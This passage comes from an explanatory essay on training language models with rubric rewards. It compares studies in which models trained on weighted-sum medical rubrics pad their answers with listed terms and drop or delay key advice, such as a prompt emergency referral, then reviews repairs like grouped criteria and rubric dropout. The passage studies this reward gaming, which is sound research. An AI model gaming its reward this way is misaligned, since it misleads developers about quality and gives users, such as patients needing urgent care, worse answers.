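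The research-plan reward also required more than including each item. An item counted only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, including ones against overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. A smaller model trained without these guidelines scored much worse with the outside grader. But the training grader judged cost poorly. Its scores indicated that the plans were becoming more efficient, while Claude's scores indicated the opposite. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude's scores were right.

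The readers' needs may matter as much as the training method. More detail could improve a research plan, since a researcher with 45 minutes to study it can skip an unnecessary experiment. The same increase in detail could make emergency advice worse if a parent with a feverish baby can't find the important sentence in a very long answer.

These explanations are hard to separate because the experiments differ in all of these ways and in the models trained. The simplest test would be to repeat the medical experiment with a word limit and change nothing else. If the reversal disappeared, length would be the main cause. If the shorter answers still had lower overall ratings, the rubrics would be missing something besides length.

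### How much depends on the judge

The medical reversal is based on language models' judgments, whereas human experts judged the research plans. Goel and colleagues also had three language models choose between the plans, using instructions similar to the experts'. They did this for the machine learning goals and for two other sets of goals, each with its own trained model. The table shows how often each judge chose the trained model's plan.

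| Judge | Machine learning | New preprints in eight subjects | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 64.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 62.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.8% | 29.3% | 28.5% |

Training improved the medical research plans according to Gemini but made them worse according to Claude. On the 100 machine-learning goals that experts also judged, the kappa between the language models' majority choice and the experts' was about 0.30. GPT-5's choices were closest to the experts', with a kappa of 0.44, while Claude's agreement with them was barely better than chance, at 0.08.

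In the medical answer study, all three panel models preferred the untrained model's answers, each on 68% to 73% of questions, so a quirk of one panel model is unlikely to explain the result. But all three had the same instructions, and language models may also share biases.

Judges given different instructions have found improvements. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that training with an expert-derived rubric also raised ratings from two judges without access to the rubric. Those judges had a reference answer and instructions to weigh correctness, completeness and relevance. The instructions did not mention brevity, so they set no explicit penalty for longer answers.

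Another check is to correct for people's or models' preference for longer answers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, training on human-written rubrics improved every measure of instruction-following and reasoning except the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, which changed by 1.3 percentage points. This result is much milder than the medical reversal. It suggests that rubric training doesn't usually ruin a model, though some of its apparent benefit may come from longer answers.

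In one study, doctors also preferred the long answers of a rubric-trained model, but language models mostly did not. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to advise on hospital patients. A language model wrote a rubric for each case using records of what later happened to the patient, while the model in training saw only the earlier records. The trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with about 3,000 for GPT-5.

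Four physicians compared answers from the trained model and GPT-5 on spine cases and on a mix of obesity and general medicine cases, without knowing which model had written each answer. When they had a preference on a spine case, they chose the trained model 85.6% of the time. On the other cases, the two models did about equally well. Most of the language models tested as judges matched the physicians' choices on the spine cases less than 15% of the time, far worse than guessing.

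This is a reason not to assume that doctors would share the panel's dislike of long medical answers. However, the study compared two different models, not one model before and after training. Reinforcement learning on the rubrics raised the model's score only from 75.3% to 78.0%. Most of the later rise to 84.9% came from merging the trained model with its original version. The physicians had also edited rubrics and used them to grade answers, which may have made the physicians value coverage more. Doctors writing hospital notes may also want details that a worried patient does not.

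Ordinary users can give different verdicts depending on the question they are asked. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), 159 people ranked advice from an original model and several trained versions. One version was trained first on reference answers and then with a reward for quality. People ranked it above the original in 56.3% of comparisons when judging longer-term help, but in only 49.5% when judging which answer they preferred at that moment. They also rated its advice as slightly more truthful and slightly more harmful. A reward based on immediate preference would not have captured the improvement in longer-term help.

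## Can the criteria be repaired?

A developer who finds that rubric training has made answers worse can change the rubric and train again. Supporters of checkable criteria expect this to work. They think each disagreement with an expert exposes a fault in the rubric, and that developers can rely on the rubric once the important faults are fixed. Supporters of expert judgment expect the model to exploit new faults as fast as people fix the old ones, so they think experts would have to keep judging the outputs.

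### Higher coverage, worse answers

The medical answer with the late advice to call 911 comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, an experiment on this question. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with about 30 criteria per question, using a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward. They then gave its answers to HealthBench questions two scores. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on broader, physician-written criteria held out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

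Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer became about four times as long. Two language models that compared answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they gave a clear and consistent verdict.

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal to gaps in the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the reversal to adding up the criterion scores. In a weighted sum, a criterion earns the same points whether it is hard or easy to meet. A response can therefore miss an emergency, which takes clinical reasoning to recognize, and make up the points with routine advice that takes almost none.

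The researchers tested this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than a harmless paraphrase changed it. If the two effects add up, an answer that loses its main advice and gains one medical term would score about six points higher than the original.

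### All-or-nothing groups

The researchers' repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

reward = (total weight of fully satisfied groups) ÷ (total weight of all groups)

The table applies both rules to two made-up answers for the patient in the car accident.

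| Group | Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care | Sends the patient to hospital now | 10 | Not met | Met |
| Urgent care | Lists warning signs | 10 | Met | Met |
| Urgent care | Says not to eat or drink beforehand | 5 | Met | Met |
| Information | Names whiplash | 7 | Met | Met |
| Information | Mentions bruising from the seat belt | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Information | Describes likely tests | 7 | Met | Not met |

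When the points are summed, A scores 35 ÷ 45, or 0.78, and B scores 32 ÷ 45, or 0.71. When the criteria are grouped, A gets none of the 25 points for urgent care and scores 0.44, while B keeps all 25 and scores 0.56. B, the answer that sends the patient to hospital, scores higher only when the criteria are grouped.

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points. A language model writes the groups once, before training.

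Passing some groups can still make up for failing another. ProRubric turned the real car accident rubric into four groups, with weights of 59 for recognizing the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails the emergency group but passes the other three scores 174 ÷ 233, or 0.75, while one that passes only the emergency group scores 0.25.

### What the controls show

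The researchers also trained versions that changed one thing at a time. The table shows averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
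| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up points for separate criteria caused part of the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help, even though that version also gave no points for formatting and deducted points for needless tests. Partial credit worked about as well as the all-or-nothing rule, so the benefit seems to come from judging related criteria together rather than from strictness.

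The choice of judge does not explain the fall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores in the table, and GPT-5.6-luna ranked 11 versions of the model in nearly the same order. Appropriateness also fell when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge, though by only 8.2 points.

The control for length is less convincing. Halving the token limit shortened the answers by 42%, but they still averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Three versions trained with a penalty for moving away from the original model scored 48 or more for appropriateness, and their answers all averaged under 5,000 characters. They had also learned less from the rubric, so either difference could explain their scores. However, ProRubric won 83% of the decided comparisons with the weighted-sum model when both had a 2,048-token limit, so brevity doesn't fully explain its advantage.

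The effect also varies by subject. In science, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points on a different scale. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, but grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2. In writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points.

### Why the repaired model still scores below the untrained one

ProRubric's 36.8 is well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off in which the untrained model's cautious answers are appropriate but omit most of what the detailed criteria ask for, while ProRubric covers more with a smaller loss of appropriateness than the weighted sum. They also acknowledge that adding material still raises the reward, because the reward adds up the groups. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters.

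One of their comparisons suggests that the trade-off can be avoided by using rubrics to select examples to imitate instead of to supply a reward. They trained the same model to imitate a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts on its rubric. The model improved on both medical measures, with appropriateness rising to 66.3 and coverage to about the same level as ProRubric's. However, it lost about five points on each of two multiple-choice tests, one medical and one scientific.

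No doctor rated the trained models' answers. On other answers that physicians had marked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses, its agreement was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician. Judges shown no rubric disagreed about the repair. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the untrained model in 67% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

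The extra criterion in the table required an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised the weighted-sum model's appropriateness by 8.2 points, and adding grouping as well raised it by another 8.9. The rubrics seem to have lacked a necessary criterion and combined the others poorly. The researchers do not count the extra criterion as part of their method because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria. It also worked mainly by penalizing padding. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's original answers on this criterion. That rose to 82% when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57% when they deleted the key sentence instead.

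Any plan to revise a rubric during training has to account for how quickly quality can fall. In a repeat of the experiment, the weighted-sum model's appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, during which it wrote about 25,600 answers. At two minutes per answer, experts could read 1% of them in less than nine hours and would probably notice so large a fall. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3, so the repair gives experts more time to notice a problem, but they still need to check.

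### Repairs that need no new expert judgment

A simpler repair is to have the judge give a single overall rating, using the whole rubric as a guide, as Gunjal and colleagues tried in 2025. This did better overall than their weighted sum. In the ProRubric study, it also matched ProRubric on appropriateness with the original criteria. But an overall rating doesn't show how much each criterion contributed, so the developer loses some of the transparency that made a rubric attractive. ProRubric also moves toward judging the answer as a whole, since its instructions call for criteria that a judge can apply only after reading all of it.

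Another repair is to add criteria during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a language model compares answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria, about eight per prompt. On AlpacaEval, adding these to human-written rubrics raised the trained model's win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-corrected win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. A variant of the method that always compared against the original model reached 54.0%, or 31.5% after the correction.

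The study also proves that omitted criteria can distort each training update by at most an amount proportional to their total weight. Adding the most important missing criteria therefore lowers that limit. But the proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum. If a late referral cancels the value of everything else in an answer, adding up the verdicts will give the wrong reward even when the list of criteria is complete.

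Several newer methods revise rubrics automatically in response to the model's behavior. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's mistakes to rewrite and reweight criteria while keeping the original requirements. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the rubric writer when the reward no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Such an update can restore differences between scores, but experts may not care about the criteria that produce those differences.

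Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, use people's overall preferences to look for qualities the criteria miss. They sort chat criteria into five dimensions, including factual reliability and communication style. As the total rubric score rose during training, scores for conciseness fell. Their first repair standardizes the scores on each dimension within a group of answers, then gives every dimension equal weight, so that a dimension with many criteria cannot dominate.

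Their second repair adds a reward model trained on preferences. The method subtracts the part of the preference score that the rubric dimensions already predict, rescales the remainder, and treats it as another dimension. For example, if an answer's preference score is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its rubric scores predict 1.0, the remainder is 0.5, which counts as evidence of something the rubric missed. The table shows average scores late in training on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that a language model judges.

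| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 |
| Rubric, weighted sum | 67.4 |
| Rubric, balanced dimensions | 72.5 |
| Preference model alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric and preference scores added | 78.1 |
| Rubric plus the recovered dimension | 79.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the preference model, and the rubric added only 2.5 points to it. This supports combining checks with judgment more than it supports letting checks govern. The recovered dimension is a number with no written criterion, so nobody can inspect it as they could a line in a rubric. Xia and colleagues tested it only on chat, because suitable preference models for medicine and science were not readily available.

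*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step instead of rewriting them. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria in that step, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the score when that criterion is hidden. The method works less well when several criteria reward the same trick. If three do, and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden at once only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together raises this to 50% and worked better in the experiments.

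With half the criteria hidden, a stronger judge's scores late in training were 30.1 in medicine and 57.4 in science, compared with 28.2 and 50.4 in ordinary training. Scores still fell from their peak, by 16.4 points in science compared with 21.5 in ordinary training. Ordinary training peaked at 31.2 in medicine, so stopping it at the right time would have worked at least as well there, though a developer needs a better judge to know when that is. As in the ProRubric study, changing the weights did not help. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers led to a score of 27.0 in medicine, below ordinary training.

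A developer might also look for unclear criteria by checking where several language models disagree. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using five models as judges. An editing model rewrote the criteria that had caused the most disagreement, without seeing any human ratings. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change (−0.007, with a range from −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

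### Repairs that use experts

*APTER* (2026) describes a process in which experts examine cases where they disagree with the judge. They decide whether the answer really failed, the judge made a mistake, the rubric for that question was flawed, or the general criteria behind the rubric were flawed. Each diagnosis leads to a different correction, which the developers use in the next round. The general criteria stay fixed during each training run, so a fault in them that appears halfway through can't be corrected until the run ends.

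Experts can also supply comments instead of writing criteria. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, repeatedly revising rubrics based on such comments improved their coverage of the important criteria in a reference rubric for five of six fields. Precision fell slightly on average because the revised rubrics contained more excessive or inappropriate criteria. Overall agreement with the reference improved in four fields. A language model made these comparisons, and closer agreement with a reference rubric does not show that a revised rubric is safer to train on.

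It is less clear whether experts have to write the rubrics themselves. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on three kinds of rubric and tested them on HealthBench. The models scored 34.8% when trained on rubrics written by people, 35.9% when a language model wrote the rubrics with the help of a reference answer, and 32.0% when it wrote them without one. The reference answers stood in for expert knowledge, so this suggests that experts can contribute by writing good answers as well as criteria. But HealthBench measures coverage, and in the ProRubric study coverage rose while appropriateness collapsed.

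Other comparisons favor human-written rubrics. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, they led to better results than generated ones on seven of nine measures. In *RubricBench*, judges were much worse at choosing the better answer with generated criteria than with human-written ones, and extra computing did not close the gap. The generated criteria covered explicit instructions well but often missed what a request implied. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks even if nobody asks for them. The benchmark deliberately includes difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary requests.

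Generated rubrics can also be much longer than those written by experts. On PRBench, a set of professional problems, experts wrote an average of 16.6 criteria per rubric, while the automated method in *Rubricon* (2026) produced 38.8. The extra criteria may fill gaps, but if most of them reward including something, they also encourage longer answers.

### Matching repairs to causes

The table matches each repair to the source of disagreement it mainly addresses.

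| Repair | Source | New expert judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of criteria (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Aggregation | No |
| One overall rating with the rubric (Gunjal and colleagues) | Aggregation | No |
| Balanced dimensions (Xia and colleagues) | Aggregation | No |
| Hidden criteria (Yang and colleagues) | Verifier | No |
| Clearer wording (Han and Kim) | Verifier | No |
| New criteria from pairs of answers (*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*) | Criteria | No |
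| Recovered dimension (Xia and colleagues) | Criteria | No, but it relies on earlier human preferences |
| Criteria from experts' comments (*Feedback-to-Rubrics*) | Criteria | Yes |
| Expert diagnosis of disagreements (*APTER*) | Mainly criteria, sometimes the verifier | Yes |

None of these repairs deals with an inconsistent or biased expert. *APTER* has no category for cases where the judge was right and the expert wrong. If doctors overrate long answers, criteria based on their comments will reward length too, and a preference model will learn the same bias. Repairs that don't use experts avoid adding new expert bias, but they cannot correct a standard that was already biased.

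Changes to aggregation probably need the least expert time, since a developer can make them once for a whole set of rubrics. Missing criteria are harder to fix because training changes the outputs. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed suggests that experts will think of some requirements only when they see the new outputs.

### Measuring the gap over several rounds

The studies of ProRubric, rubric dropout and dimension recovery used language models to measure how well the repairs worked. Whether criteria can govern depends on what happens after experts judge the outputs and someone revises the rubric and retrains the model.

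An experiment could run four or five such rounds. In each round, researchers would train a fresh copy of the original model on the latest rubric, then ask experts to compare its answers with the original's on new questions. The gap is the difference between how often the rubric prefers the trained model and how often the experts do. With 400 independent comparisons, chance could move the experts' preference rate by about five percentage points either way. At four minutes each, the comparisons would take experts about 27 hours per round.

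Different experts should revise the rubric and measure the gap, since people may favor answers that meet criteria they wrote. A second series of rounds should use only automatic revision. If the gap shrank equally in both series, developers would need experts to check the results but not to revise the rubric.

Some of the gap will come from the experts' mistakes. Suppose the trained model's answer is truly better in 90% of pairs and a perfect rubric always identifies the better answer. If each expert is right 82% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for GDPval, individual experts will prefer the trained model in only about 76% of pairs. No change to the rubric should close this 14-point gap. Majority votes of three experts would reduce it to about seven points if their errors were independent. Repeating some comparisons would help researchers estimate how much of the remaining gap is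 noise.

If the gap between the automated checks and expert judgment kept shrinking toward that level and stayed small during longer training, training could rely on the checks, with occasional audits. But expert judgment would have to remain part of training if each revision to the criteria fixed one fault and the next round of training exposed another just as large.
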